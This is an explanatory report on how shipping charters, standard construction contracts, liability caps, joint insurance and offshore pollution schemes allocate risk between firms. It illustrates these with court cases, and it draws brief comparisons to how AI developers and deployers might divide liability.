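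| Loading, stowing, discharging or other handling of cargo | Nothing | $1 million | Half each if the charter makes the master responsible for handling, but all on the owner if the charterer then proves that unseaworthiness caused the bad handling |
| Missing cargo, or cargo carried past its port | $500,000 | $500,000 | All on one side if clear and irrefutable evidence shows that its pilferage, act or neglect caused the claim |
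| Anything else, including delay | $500,000 | $500,000 | All on one side if clear and irrefutable evidence shows that its act or neglect caused the claim |

These shares override any conflicting term in the charter. A party can use them only after it has properly settled and paid the cargo claim, and it must normally have notified the other side within 24 months of the cargo's delivery. The sum to be shared includes the cost of defending against the merchant's claim but not the cost of pursuing the other party to the charter.

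The formula also works along a chain of charters, because each firm shares only the amount it has borne. Suppose the charterer has hired the ship out again on the same terms. If a $1 million claim falls in the last row, the owner bears $500,000, and the charterer and sub-charterer each bear $250,000. If bad stowage caused the claim, the whole $1 million passes down to the sub-charterer. But if only the second charter makes the master responsible for handling, the charterer pays the owner $1 million and recovers only $500,000 from the sub-charterer. As with flow-down clauses offshore, a small mismatch between two contracts leaves the middle firm with a loss.

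Someone still has to decide which row a claim belongs in, and the leading case on this is the Court of Appeal's *Transgrain Shipping (Singapore) Pte Ltd v Yangtze Navigation (Hong Kong) Co Ltd* (2017). In 2012 a charterer sent soya bean meal from South America to Iran on the Yangtze Xing Hua. Nobody had paid for the cargo when the ship arrived, so the charterer kept it waiting offshore for more than four months. The arbitrators remarked that this gave the charterer cheap floating storage. Part of the meal overheated, and the owner settled a €5 million claim for €2,654,238.

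The arbitrators found that the crew had monitored the cargo properly and that the charterer had not been at fault in loading it. The meal was too moist for such a long wait. An equal split would have cost each side €1,327,119. The arbitrators instead decided that the charterer's decisions were an "act" that had caused the damage, and they made the charterer pay the full amount.

The charterer appealed, arguing that "act" had to mean a blameworthy act because it appeared beside the word "neglect". If any act were enough, it said, the original order to load the cargo would always make the charterer pay in full. The judges disagreed. Lord Justice Hamblen said that an act is something done, and that other parts of the formula also apply without fault. For example, an owner pays for unseaworthiness even if it took every reasonable precaution. The agreement also contains no standard for judging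 blame. Lord Justice Longmore thought the charterer's worry exaggerated, because the act must have caused the claim and courts do not inquire into the "causes of causes".

The charterer's worry has proved harder to dismiss than the judges expected. They did not have to decide whether ordering the ship to load a cargo that is bound to spoil is enough by itself to make the charterer bear the whole loss, because the long wait had also contributed. *The Scope of the Implied Indemnity* (Matsushita, 2025) reports four arbitration awards from the same period or later, which split evenly on whether the order was enough. On a $1 million claim, the choice of arbitrators could therefore change what the charterer owes by $500,000.

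Amendments can also cause disputes. Clyde & Co's *MARIA* (2018) describes an appeal over whether a 2004 charter contained the kind of amendment that changes liability for cargo handling from the charterer alone to an equal split with the owner. Even so, the formula seems to settle most claims cheaply. Gard's *Inter-Club New York Produce Exchange Agreement 2011 (as amended July 2025)* (2025) says that the agreement still works well and that the industry has widely adopted it. Gard is one of the clubs that wrote the agreement, but most owners and charterers choose to include it.

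### Paying for the consequences of an order

The employment clause in a time charter puts the captain under the charterer's orders about the ship's commercial use. In return, the charterer indemnifies the owner against the consequences of obeying those orders. Some forms state this indemnity expressly, and English courts imply it into the New York Produce Exchange form of 1946, which does not state it.

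The case of the Island Archon shows why. Its owner chartered the ship out for 36 months in 1979, and the charterer ordered it to Iraq. Port authorities there issued certificates of missing or damaged cargo that were often unreliable, but local courts treated them as conclusive, according to Magrath (1994), in *Law Report*. The owner lost time and money because it had to give security before the ship could leave Basra. The charterer was entitled to send the ship to Iraq, so it had not broken the contract.

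The Court of Appeal still made the charterer pay. Lord Justice Evans reasoned that an owner would give a charterer free choice of voyages and cargoes only if the charterer covered the resulting losses. Sir Donald Nicholls added that the charterer need not cover losses that the owner, on a fair reading of the charter, had accepted.

That limit matters most when the owner's decision also contributed to the loss, as in the UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012). Petroleo Brasileiro, a Brazilian oil company, had chartered a tanker, the Kos, and missed a hire payment in 2008. The owner ended the charter, as the contract allowed, while the ship was in a Brazilian port with some of the charterer's oil on board. Market rates had risen well above the charter rate, and the two sides argued for a day and a half about continuing on new terms. Removing the oil kept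 the ship in port for 2.64 days in all. The owner claimed hire at the market rate and the cost of fuel for that time.

The lower courts refused to apply the indemnity because the owner had chosen to end the charter. The Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Sumption said that the charterer's order had to be an "effective cause" of the loss, but not necessarily the only one. The ship had to unload the oil somewhere, and the oil was on board because the charterer had ordered the ship to load it.

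Lord Sumption also explained that the indemnity does not cover the ordinary risks and costs of the service, such as marine growth on the hull, because the owner is already paid for them through hire. The cost of sailing empty to the next job would probably fall on the owner too, as would losses from its own negligence. A foreseeable loss is easier to recover in a negligence claim but harder to recover under this indemnity, because the more foreseeable a loss was, the more likely it is that the owner accepted it as part of the work.

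Drawing that line takes commercial judgment, so results are hard to predict. In the Grand Amanda case, a charterer ordered a ship to carry soya beans from Uruguay to China. The beans spoiled because of their own condition, and the international rules on sea carriage normally excuse a shipowner from liability for such damage. A court in Wuhan nevertheless held the owner liable for careless handling. In the London arbitration that followed, both sides agreed that the Chinese court had been wrong about the cause. The arbitrators ordered the charterer to pay the owner $6,030,603.53, and the High Court upheld the award in 2025.

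According to Matsushita, the judge gave weight to the charterer's control over which cargo the ship carried and between which ports. Whether the owner could have foreseen such a judgment was relevant but not decisive, and the owner did not accept the risk merely by insuring against cargo claims. Britannia P&I's *THE GRAND AMANDA* (2025) notes that the charter also made the charterer responsible for risks arising from the cargo, so an owner without such a term may have a harder case.

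The Grand Amanda's charter included the Inter-Club Agreement, which could have left the owner with half the loss. The arbitrators held that the agreement did not apply because it covered only claims that the parties had "settled", and a court had decided this one. One of the arbitrators had raised that argument and the owner adopted it, probably because the indemnity offered full recovery. Matsushita thinks the arbitrators misread the word. The clubs evidently agreed, since their 2025 revision states that settled claims include those decided by a court or tribunal. Charters that adopted an earlier version may still contain the old wording, and it is debatable whether a clause adopting the agreement "or any subsequent modification" includes revisions made after the charter was signed.

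### The promise to choose a safe port

A charterer that chooses the port usually promises that it will be safe for the ship. Under the standard test, from a 1958 case, a port is safe if, leaving aside any "abnormal occurrence", the ship can reach it, use it and leave without meeting dangers that good seamanship cannot avoid. The promise is a prediction, made when the charterer orders the ship to the port, that the port will be safe while the ship is there, so the charterer does not break it if something unexpected later makes the port unsafe.

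In September 2006 a Japanese charterer, Daiichi, ordered the Ocean Victory to carry 170,000 tonnes of iron ore from South Africa to Kashima in Japan. Daiichi had hired the ship from a Chinese firm, Sinochart, which had hired it from a company related to the owner. That company leased the ship without a crew, under what is called a demise charter. Each contract contained much the same safe port promise, so a claim could pass down the chain.

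On 24 October a long swell threatened the ship at its berth, while a northerly gale was blowing in the only channel out. The captain tried to leave, but the ship hit a breakwater, ran aground and later broke in two. One of its insurers took over the owner's claim. The trial judge awarded $137.7 million, made up of $88.5 million for the ship, $34.5 million for removing the wreck, $12 million for salvage expenses and $2.7 million in lost hire.

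The trial judge reasoned that the port was unsafe because swells and northerly gales were both normal at Kashima, even if they rarely came together. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and the UK Supreme Court upheld the reversal in *Gard Marine and Energy Limited v China National Chartering Company Limited* (2017), holding that the combination itself had to be normal. The charterers owed nothing because no ship in the port's history had been trapped in that way and the storm had been exceptional in its speed, length and severity.

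The judges refused to make the charterer liable for every foreseeable danger. Anyone can foresee an earthquake in San Francisco, but that does not make earthquakes a normal feature of its port. Lord Clarke described a division of risk with three parts:

- The owner bears losses that ordinary good seamanship would have avoided.
- The charterer bears losses from dangers that were predictable as normal for that ship at that time, and that good seamanship could not avoid.
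- The owner, and ultimately the insurer of the ship, bears losses from abnormal events.

This dispute lasted more than ten years, although Lord Clarke thought safe port disputes should be reasonably straightforward. Judges reached opposite results on the same weather because some considered the swell and the gale separately and others considered them together. The safe port promise is therefore clear about which firm bears which kind of danger, but applying it to an unusual danger is expensive. Girvin (2017) lists several tanker forms with a less strict promise, under which the charterer need only exercise due diligence in choosing a safe port, so the owner has to show carelessness.

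Other terms in the chain of charters can also cancel the charterer's promise of a safe port. Watson Farley & Williams reports that three of the five Supreme Court judges held that the insurance terms in the demise charter would have barred the claim for the ship's value even if Kashima had been unsafe. A charterer may also be unable to pay. Arbitrators held the charterer of the Solomon Trader liable for about $47 million for the ship's grounding, but the charterer went into liquidation before paying. Its insurance policy covered only sums it had already paid, so its insurer did not have to cover the claim, according to EGA Legal's *MS Amlin Marine NV v King Trader Ltd & Ors*.

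### Undisclosed dangers in the cargo

The rule on dangerous cargo comes from the Hague Rules, a 1924 international convention whose terms many bills of lading adopt. Article IV rule 6 makes whoever ships dangerous goods liable for the resulting damage and expense unless the carrier knew what the goods were and agreed to take them. Lawyers argued for about 140 years over who should bear the loss under English law if neither the shipper nor the carrier could have known of the danger.

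The House of Lords settled the question in 1998 in a case about the ship Giannis NK. In November 1990 a shipper loaded a groundnut product onto it in Senegal for delivery to the Dominican Republic. Neither the shipper nor the shipowner knew that khapra beetles had infested the product. According to the CMI Database, the insects could not reach the wheat pellets in the other holds, but the authorities in Puerto Rico and the Dominican Republic turned away the ship and all its cargo because of them. Both cargoes were dumped at sea.

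The Lords held the shipper liable without fault. According to the UK P&I Club, they also read "dangerous" broadly, to include goods that threaten other goods even if they cannot harm the ship. The Independent adds that the threat need not be direct, which is why a quarantine was enough. This breadth makes the rule more valuable to shipowners but makes liability harder for shippers to predict, since a foreign port's response can make a harmless-looking cargo dangerous.

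Under a time charter, the charterer may be liable for dangerous goods that its customers shipped. An explosion on the container ship MSC Flaminia in 2012 killed three crew members and led to the destruction of hundreds of containers. Arbitrators ordered the charterer, MSC, to pay the shipowner about $200 million for losses from the dangerous cargo and for unpaid hire, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary*. A charterer can try to recover the money from the firm that shipped the goods, but that firm may be far too small to cover the loss.

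MSC also tried to reduce what it owed under a 1976 convention that lets shipowners and charterers limit their total liability for an accident. It asked for a limit of about £28.2 million (UK Supreme Court, 2025, case page). The judges accepted that a charterer can sometimes limit its liability to an owner. In this case, they allowed it only for the cost of discharging and decontaminating cargo, according to Wiss-Carline (2026), in *MSC Flaminia [2025] UKSC 14*.

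A shipowner can also bargain away the protection to win business, but the clubs now discourage this. Since 20 February 2026, a member that has waived or limited its rights under Article IV rule 6 can recover the extra loss from its club only at the discretion of the club's board (Walton 2025, *Rights of recourse*). The clubs have made the rule close to compulsory without any change in the law.

### What triggers payment, and what it costs to prove

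| Device | What triggers payment | Is proof of fault needed? | What the parties argue about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-Club Agreement | A category of cause | No. Neglect can end an equal split, but so can a blameless act | Which category applies, and whether an act caused the claim |
| Employment indemnity | An order the charterer gave | No | Whether the order was an effective cause, and whether the owner had accepted the risk |
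| Safe port promise | A place the charterer chose | No, except under forms that require only due diligence | Whether the danger was normal for the port |
| Dangerous cargo rule | A danger the carrier did not know about | No | Whether the goods were dangerous, what the carrier knew, and what caused the damage |

The fixed shares are probably the cheapest to apply. The firms need only agree on a category, and an equal split applies when nobody can establish the cause. The two equal-split categories also lower the stakes, because either side can gain at most $500,000 on a $1 million claim, and only with very strong evidence. The other three devices usually give the owner everything or nothing. With $137.7 million at stake, the Ocean Victory's insurer had good reason to go on litigating for years.

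The dangerous cargo rule is easy to apply when an inspector can find beetles in a hold, but hard to apply when a fire has destroyed the evidence. How easy it is to apply the indemnity for following the charterer's orders depends on the kind of loss. An owner that signed a bill of lading on onerous terms at the charterer's request can show the order and the cost from its own files. An owner claiming for a loss caused by a foreign court has to establish what risks owners normally accept, and experienced arbitrators can disagree about that.

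The charterer can also use the owner's fault as a defence. An owner cannot use the indemnity for losses that its own negligence caused, or blame the port for a danger that good seamanship would have avoided. A charterer facing a large claim therefore has a reason to investigate the crew's conduct, even though the owner did not have to prove that anyone was careless. Knock-for-knock indemnities avoid this inquiry more completely.

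Charter clauses assign much of the loss to the firm that controls its source. The owner pays for losses caused by defects in the ship, while the charterer pays for those caused by the cargo it selects and the normal dangers of the ports it chooses. The main exception is abnormal events, such as freak storms, which neither firm controls. The owner bears those losses because it insures the ship.

A developer similarly supplies a model and is in the best position to find its defects, while a deployer decides what tasks the model does and what data it can use. The comparison is weakest for AI agents, because a deployer may set only the goal and let the model choose steps that, on a ship, a charterer would have ordered or a captain would have refused.

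## Engineering contract templates and how they assign risk

The standard forms for building and engineering work start from the same idea as the charters but apply it to a longer list of risks, from mistakes in drawings to unexpected rock. The two parties are the employer, which commissions and pays for the work, and the contractor, which carries it out.

### Who writes the forms

Many international projects use forms from FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers. Three national associations founded FIDIC in 1913, and it now has members in about 90 countries. Users know its main forms by the colours of their covers. By 2019 the World Bank had signed a five-year agreement to use them, according to White & Case's *Introduction to the FIDIC suite of contracts* (2020).

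Consulting engineers often work for employers, but they are neither the buyers nor the builders. The latest Red Book, FIDIC's *Conditions of Contract for Construction* (2017), lists engineers and lawyers as drafters, and a contractors' association and development bank staff among the reviewers. FIDIC kept the final decision for itself, whereas buyers and sellers shared control of the LOGIC forms used offshore.

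British building projects often use forms from the Joint Contracts Tribunal (JCT), whose members include bodies representing property companies, local councils, contractors, architects and surveyors. The current JCT forms date from 2024. British public works more often use the New Engineering Contract, which the Institution of Civil Engineers publishes. The fourth edition, NEC4, appeared in 2017. It is shorter and plainer than the other templates and requires the parties to act in a spirit of mutual trust and co-operation.

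### Giving a risk to the firm that can control it

Construction lawyers usually credit the principle to Max Abrahamson, and the engineer Nael Bunni later reduced it to four questions. FIDIC (2019), in *The FIDIC Golden Principles*, adopts them as the basis for a fair contract:

- Who can best control the risk or its consequences?
- Who can best foresee it?
- Who can best bear it?
- Who gains or suffers most in the end if it happens?

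In his own version, Abrahamson also considers whether a firm can pass the risk on economically, for example to an insurer (White & Case, *Allocation of risk in construction contracts*, 2018).

The questions about who should bear a risk can have different answers. For example, nobody on a project controls whether there is rock under the site. The contractor knows better how to dig through it, but the employer chose the site, had longer to study it and will own the finished building. White & Case (2020) accept that fairness in allocating risk is ultimately subjective, and that an employer will also consider the market, politics and its lenders' demands. FIDIC deals with this by selling several forms that put different amounts of risk on the contractor.

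| | Red Book | Yellow Book | Silver Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs the works | Mostly the employer | The contractor | The contractor |
| Who bears errors in the employer's site data | The employer | The employer | The contractor, with few exceptions |
| Who bears ground conditions that an experienced contractor could not have foreseen | The employer | The employer | The contractor |
| Who first decides a contractor's claim | An engineer whom the employer appoints | An engineer whom the employer appoints | The employer's own representative |

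Suppose a contractor wins a job for $50 million and then hits unforeseeable rock that adds $6 million to its costs. It can recover the $6 million under the Red or Yellow Book but must bear it under the Silver Book, so a sensible bidder on a Silver Book contract raises its price. A bidder that puts the chance of rock at one in four needs to add at least $1.5 million, which the employer pays whether or not the rock is there. In return, the employer knows the price early, which lenders like.

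FIDIC says in its guidance that the Silver Book is unsuitable if bidders lack the time or information to check the employer's requirements. A contractor that cannot check them has to guess what it is taking on, and the employer may end up with an inflated price or a contractor that has badly underestimated the job.

NEC4 uses a numerical threshold instead of judgment for one common risk, bad weather. The contractor can claim extra time and money only if such weather occurs, on average, less than once in ten years according to local records. A threshold like this might have spared the Ocean Victory's owners and charterers much of their years of litigation over whether a storm was abnormal. But it requires decades of reliable records, which few other risks have.

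### Damage, indemnities and the cap

Under FIDIC's 2017 forms, the contractor looks after the works from the start of the job until the employer takes them over. If a half-built wall collapses before then, the contractor normally rebuilds it at its own cost, even if the contractor was not careless. The exceptions, which lawyers used to call the employer's risks, include faults in the employer's design, damage from the employer's use of part of the works, and events such as war or an earthquake. The 2017 edition added acts and defaults of the employer's staff and its other contractors, according to Mondaq's *FIDIC Yellow Book 2017*. If one of these causes the collapse, the engineer can tell the contractor to rebuild at the employer's expense.

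This is nearly the reverse of the knock-for-knock rule on damage to a platform. The difference makes sense because the building contractor runs the site, often alone, and the work in progress is usually worth no more than its contract price.

Harm to other people and property falls under a separate set of indemnities. The contractor indemnifies the employer against claims for injuries that arise from the work, unless the employer's side caused them through carelessness or breach of contract. For damage to property other than the works, the contractor pays only to the extent it was at fault. The International Bar Association's *Sample amendments to the Indemnities and Limitation of liability provisions* points out this difference in the 1999 wording. The contractor also indemnifies the employer for the contractor's design and for intellectual property infringement, and the employer gives some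 indemnities in return. Unlike knock-for-knock clauses, these indemnities often require establishing who was at fault. A party that receives a claim loses its indemnity if it does not notify the other party within 28 days, as Hughes notes.

The contract caps the contractor's total liability to the employer at a figure the parties choose, or at the contract price agreed at the outset if they leave the figure blank. Lawyers had argued over whether the cap in the 1999 edition also limited the indemnities. The 2017 edition specified which indemnities fall outside the cap, including those for injury, property damage and intellectual property. The cap also does not apply in cases of fraud or deliberate default, and the 2017 edition added gross negligence to these exceptions.

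### Change orders, early warnings and dispute boards

Because few large projects are built exactly as first drawn, FIDIC's Red Book lets the engineer order a change, called a variation. The contractor must start on it and, within 28 days, describe its methods, the effect on the timetable and the price it wants. If the two sides cannot agree, the engineer decides. The contractor can object to a variation on a few grounds, such as a threat to safety.

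A time charterer also pays for the consequences of its orders, but usually after a loss, once arbitrators have considered whether the order caused it. A change order sets the price while everyone still remembers the original task. Similarly, under the Red Book, if a law changes after a fixed date shortly before bidding closes, the contract price rises or falls with the contractor's costs.

NEC4 requires the contractor and the project manager, who runs the contract for the employer, to give each other an early warning as soon as either learns of something that could raise the price, delay the work or make the finished works perform badly. They record each warning in a register and can call a meeting to find a solution.

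A contractor that reports a problem late can lose money. Suppose it notices in March that the employer's drawing mistakenly runs a foundation through an existing pipe. Fixing the mistake would cost £100,000 then, but the contractor doesn't report it until June, when the fix costs £400,000. The project manager can calculate the payment as if the contractor had given the warning in March, which leaves the contractor £300,000 short. In 2017, FIDIC added a duty to give advance warning but no comparable financial penalty, so a firm has less reason to report an embarrassing problem.

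Under FIDIC's 2017 forms, the parties appoint a standing board of independent experts near the start of the project to decide disputes. Either party can refer a dispute to the board, which normally has 84 days to decide. Both must follow the decision at once, even if they disagree with it. A dissatisfied party has 28 days to object and must then allow at least another 28 for a settlement before it can start arbitration. The parties can therefore postpone arbitration until the project is finished.

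Under earlier practice, the employer hired and paid the engineer, who decided the contractor's claims and then ruled on disputes over those decisions. FIDIC created dispute boards partly to end that conflict of interest. In Britain, Parliament went further in 1996 and gave parties to most construction contracts a right to take disputes to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days.

### Reasonable care or a promised result

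All these clauses depend on what the contractor has promised. If the structure fails, a contractor that promised reasonable skill and care is not in breach if it worked as a competent professional would, but one that promised a result, which lawyers often call fitness for purpose, is in breach however careful it was. JCT's design and build form requires only the care of a competent professional designer, while FIDIC's Yellow Book requires the finished works to be fit for their purpose.

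The UK Supreme Court dealt with the difference in a case about 60 turbine foundations off the coast of Scotland. In 2006 the energy company E.ON invited bids for the foundations of two wind farms at Robin Rigg in the Solway Firth. In its technical requirements, E.ON told bidders to follow J101, an international design standard from an independent certification agency. The Danish contractor MT Højgaard won the bid, designed the foundations according to the standard and finished them in February 2009. They began to fail in April 2010, according to Mills & Reeve's *Fit for purpose insurance on design and build*.

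The fault came from a formula in J101 containing a value that was wrong by a factor of about ten, so designers who used it greatly overestimated the strength of the foundations. The repairs cost €26.25 million, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017). Højgaard had followed the instructions in E.ON's documents, but those documents also required a design that would "ensure a lifetime of twenty years in every aspect without planned replacement".

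The High Court held Højgaard liable. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision because it thought the twenty-year promise conflicted with the instruction to follow J101, and that the instruction should prevail. In August 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously restored the finding of liability. The judges saw no real conflict, because the technical requirements set only minimum standards and left the contractor to work out where the design needed to be stronger. They added that courts generally hold a contractor to the result it promised, even if the customer specified or approved the design.

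If Højgaard had promised only reasonable care, it would probably not have been liable, since a competent designer could rely on a formula in a recognised standard. The agency that published the faulty formula was not a party to the case. A firm that promises a result therefore takes on the risk of mistakes in the standards it uses, whether or not it could have found them.

The twenty-year promise could have meant that every foundation would last twenty years, or only that the design was good enough for them to be expected to. The Supreme Court did not have to choose because Højgaard had broken the promise on either reading. CMS's *MT Højgaard* explains why the choice could matter in other cases. The J101 standard accepted a chance of failure between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and such random failures would breach a guarantee for each foundation but not a promise about the design. Any supplier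 whose product fails at a known rate therefore has reason to ask for the weaker promise.

The stronger promise, fitness for purpose, can be less valuable than it looks because the contractor's insurance may not cover it. Lawyers often advise against fitness for purpose clauses for this reason, according to Building's *A fitness for purpose obligation has been ratified by the highest court*. If the contractor then cannot pay, the employer is left with defective works and a valid claim it cannot collect on. FIDIC's 2017 forms go further by adding an indemnity for design errors that leave the works unfit for purpose. Baatz criticises the drafting because the clause literally indemnifies the employer against the errors themselves, when it presumably means their consequences.

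### An exception that removed the cap

Exceptions to a liability cap can limit the protection it gives, as a dispute over a software contract showed. In 2013 the Thai company PTT hired Triple Point Technology to adapt and install a system for managing its commodity trading, at an initial price of $6.92 million. The work ran late, the two companies disagreed over payment, and Triple Point stopped work in 2014. PTT ended the contract the following year. Triple Point sued for unpaid fees, but the trial judge found that it had been negligent in planning, staffing and managing the project.

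The contract in the UK Supreme Court case *Triple Point Technology, Inc v PTT Public Company Ltd* (2021) limited Triple Point's total liability to the price it had received, $1,038,000. The same clause also limited PTT's remedies, then lifted the limits for liability resulting from "fraud, negligence, gross negligence or wilful misconduct". PTT also had a claim for liquidated damages, a sum the parties fix in advance for each day of delay, whatever the actual loss. The judgment sets out how three courts reached three different totals from the same facts.

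| Court | Delay damages | Other damages | What PTT could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Court, 2017 | $3,459,278, outside the cap | Capped at $1,038,000 | $4,497,278 |
| Court of Appeal, 2019 | $154,662, inside the cap | Inside the same cap | $1,038,000 |
| Supreme Court, 2021 | $3,459,278, no cap because of negligence | $11,204,757, no cap because of negligence | $14,664,035 |

The lower courts thought "negligence" in the exception had to mean a separate wrong outside the contract. They reasoned that Triple Point's main duty was to work with reasonable care, so if every careless breach lifted the cap, the cap would limit almost nothing.

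The Supreme Court disagreed by three to two. Lady Arden pointed out that no one had given a realistic example of such a separate wrong, and that the clause covered only liability under the contract. The cap still had an effect, because it limited Triple Point's liability for breaking strict promises, such as to supply software without defects, when it had not been careless. Lord Leggatt also applied the presumption against giving up valuable rights. Triple Point's standard licence lifted its cap for fraud, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The negotiated contract added plain "negligence" to that list, and he would not treat the addition as pointless.

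Lord Sales, with Lord Hodge, dissented. He thought the parties had plainly meant to limit liability for careless work, and that PTT's reading gave Triple Point protection in one sentence and removed it in the next. He also called the contract a one-off with no wider significance. The wording may be a one-off, but this kind of mistake is easy to repeat because drafters tend to copy lists of exceptions from other contracts. Here, one ordinary word in the list multiplied the amount Triple Point owed by 14.

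Drafters should compare each exception to the liability cap with the supplier's main duty. If that duty is to take care, an exception for negligence removes most of the cap's protection and gives the customer a strong reason to prove that a failure was careless. An exception for gross negligence keeps the cap in place for ordinary mistakes, but the parties may still dispute what "gross" means. A contract that caps liability for careless delays but not for careless injuries has to list the kinds of loss.

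The amount used to calculate a cap also matters. Triple Point's cap was small because PTT had paid for only the first stage when the project collapsed. FIDIC's default, which uses the full agreed price, would have set the cap at $6.92 million. The fee-based caps in AI developers' terms are also low in a customer's first months, when the customer has paid little.

The case also shows that judges deciding a dispute over a custom contract can look to standard forms for evidence of what firms in the trade normally agree, a use the forms' publishers may not have had in mind. Triple Point argued that it owed delay damages only for work it had eventually finished, and Lord Leggatt asked its lawyers for a standard form that worked that way. They offered FIDIC's Yellow Book, but it provided the opposite, and he took that as support for PTT's reading.

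### One insurance policy for the whole project

If each firm on a building site had its own insurer, the insurers could spend years suing one another after a fire. Many construction contracts therefore require a single policy covering the works in the joint names of the employer and the contractor, often with subcontractors included. The insurer pays for the repairs and normally cannot recover the money from any firm it has insured against that loss, even the one that caused the fire.

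The House of Lords considered this arrangement in *Co-operative Retail Services v Taylor Young Partnership* (2002). The Co-operative had hired Wimpey under a 1980 JCT form to build a headquarters in Rochdale, and Wimpey had hired Hall Electrical. A fire broke out while Hall was commissioning a generator. The joint insurance policy covered Wimpey and Hall but not the project's consultants, Taylor Young and Hoare Lea. The Co-operative sued the consultants, who claimed a contribution from Wimpey and Hall.

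Before anyone had proved who caused the fire, the judges assumed that all four firms were to blame and refused the consultants' claim for contribution from Wimpey and Hall. CMS's *The House of Lords’ Decision in CRS v Taylor Young Partnership Limited* explains that Lord Hope read the contract as replacing the ordinary rules on compensation. Wimpey had to repair the building, the insurance money would pay for it, and Wimpey and Hall owed the Co-operative no damages. The two firms therefore owed the consultants no contribution under the 1978 Act.

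Under the JCT arrangement, a consultant who is 10% to blame for a fire that costs £1 million may have to pay the whole £1 million, because the firms on the joint insurance policy are not liable. isurv's *Co-operative Retail Services Ltd v Taylor Young Partnership* calls this a severe flaw. Joint insurance protects the firms on the policy partly at the expense of those left off it, much as Asco's indemnity left Enviroco to bear the cost of the Peterhead fire. The simplest remedy is to add the consultants to the policy, which would raise the premium. CMS doubts that a clause limiting a consultant's payment to its fair share would help, because such clauses usually compare the consultant's liability with that of the others, and in this case the others had none. Lord Bingham thought the problem would not have arisen if the consultants' insurers had asked the right questions beforehand.

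Later cases depended on the contract's exact wording. Rolls-Royce had agreed to insure existing buildings in the joint names of itself and others, including "contractors". After a flood, the court assumed that Tyco, the firm installing the sprinklers, was at fault. Tyco's contract called it "the Contractor", and the Court of Appeal held that "contractors" with a small c did not include it, a result Pemble describes as odd.

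A building contract can also leave a firm with less protection than the insurance policy appears to give. After work on Twickenham Stadium for the 2015 Rugby World Cup, insurers paid the Rugby Football Union (RFU) about £3.3 million for damage the RFU blamed on defective ducts, then pursued the contractor, FM Conway (see Kennedys' *Co-insurances defences in construction claims*). Conway was named on the policy, which on its face covered such damage. In 2023 the Court of Appeal allowed the claim to go ahead because the building contract had not promised Conway cover for its own defective work. CMS's *Contractors beware* advises contractors to check the contract as well as the policy. An insurer's promise not to sue, written into the policy, would be safer for a contractor than relying on being named as a co-insured.

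### Whether balanced forms and boards reduce disputes

FIDIC claims that a balanced contract makes disputes less likely and keeps prices moderate, and that boards resolve disputes faster and more cheaply than arbitration. The Golden Principles cite long experience in support of this but give no figures, and FIDIC earns much of its income from selling the forms. The Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes boards, has long reported that very few of the disputes they hear go on to arbitration or court. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because employers that pay for a standing board tend to have large projects and to be somewhat willing to co-operate. A firm may also drop a dispute because another round would cost too much, even if it disagrees with the board's decision.

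The claim that dispute boards are quicker than arbitration is easier to accept, because their 84-day limit is far shorter than most arbitrations. It is much less certain that balanced terms themselves prevent disputes. Testing this would require comparing similar projects under balanced and one-sided terms, but employers choose their terms partly according to how risky the project is.

Many contracts that carry a standard form's name are no longer balanced. FIDIC complained in 2019 that users were changing its forms so heavily and so often that the results misled bidders. Its examples include moving the risk of unforeseeable ground conditions to the contractor under a Yellow Book, cutting the time for notifying a claim to five days, and making the engineer get the employer's approval before deciding a claim. Reed Smith (2019) agrees that many final contracts no longer reflect the fairness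 FIDIC claims for its forms. Charles Russell Speechlys likewise describes property companies attaching more than 100 pages of "standard" amendments to JCT contracts.

The employer usually drafts the tender documents, and a contractor that objects to them risks losing the job. FIDIC says that a contract that breaks its principles should not be called a FIDIC contract, but the parties can still sign such a contract. JCT's software offers a more practical safeguard. It tracks every amendment and prevents users from deleting some provisions, so a bidder can at least see what has changed. FIDIC's software had no such restrictions when Charles Russell Speechlys compared the two.

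## Who pays for catastrophes and injured outsiders, and what insurers require

Even a balanced standard form that the parties have not amended binds only the firms that sign it, so it cannot guarantee that anyone will pay a fisherman who loses a season's income to an oil spill or a family that has to leave home after a reactor accident.

The largest accidents cost more than most firms own. Deepwater Horizon, which released nearly 5 million barrels of oil, showed that only the very largest companies could cover the worst offshore accidents, according to the European Commission's *Liability, Compensation and Financial Security for Offshore Accidents* (2015). If a smaller operator went bankrupt, the state, local communities and other businesses that depend on the sea would bear the cost. This worried the Commission's staff because smaller firms were moving into the industry as technology opened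 up deeper water.

### Oil spills

An operator's promise to cover its contractors against blowouts and well pollution, such as BP's promise to Transocean, allocates losses only between the firms. It does not directly help a fisherman harmed by the pollution. Under ordinary English law, he has to prove that a firm was negligent.

North Sea operators made it easier for outsiders to claim through the Offshore Pollution Liability Agreement (OPOL), a contract they signed in September 1974 that took effect on 1 May 1975, according to i-law's *Offshore Pollution Liability Agreement, 1974, as Amended*. Each operator accepts strict liability, up to $250 million per incident, for pollution damage from its own offshore facilities and for the cost of cleaning up. A claimant writes to the operator with the date, place, damage and approximate sum, and does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

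In slides for an industry conference, Niall Scott, then OPOL's managing director, listed membership as a condition of an operating licence, so an operator had little choice about joining. Marine Link's *OPOL Appoints Charles Taylor for Administration/Financial Services* (2013) calls the scheme voluntary, but adds that every operator then active on the UK continental shelf belonged to it.

Operators must prove in advance that they can pay. Under OPOL's *Rules of the Offshore Pollution Liability Association Limited* (2017), an operator can do this with insurance of at least $250 million per incident and $500 million a year, a guarantee from a financially strong firm, or a good credit rating of its own. The insurer must not let other kinds of claim draw on that cover and must warn the association before cancelling it. If the operator fails to pay, the association investigates and its directors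 decide how much the other members must contribute. OPOL has no standing fund, as Scott's slides show, so members pay for a competitor's spill only after the competitor defaults.

The agreement restricts withdrawal, since the guarantee would mean little if members could leave when a claim looked likely. An operator that still runs facilities covered by the agreement can normally withdraw only within 60 days of voting against an amendment that passed, and it remains bound for earlier incidents. Ending the scheme requires 75% of the votes and at least three years' notice.

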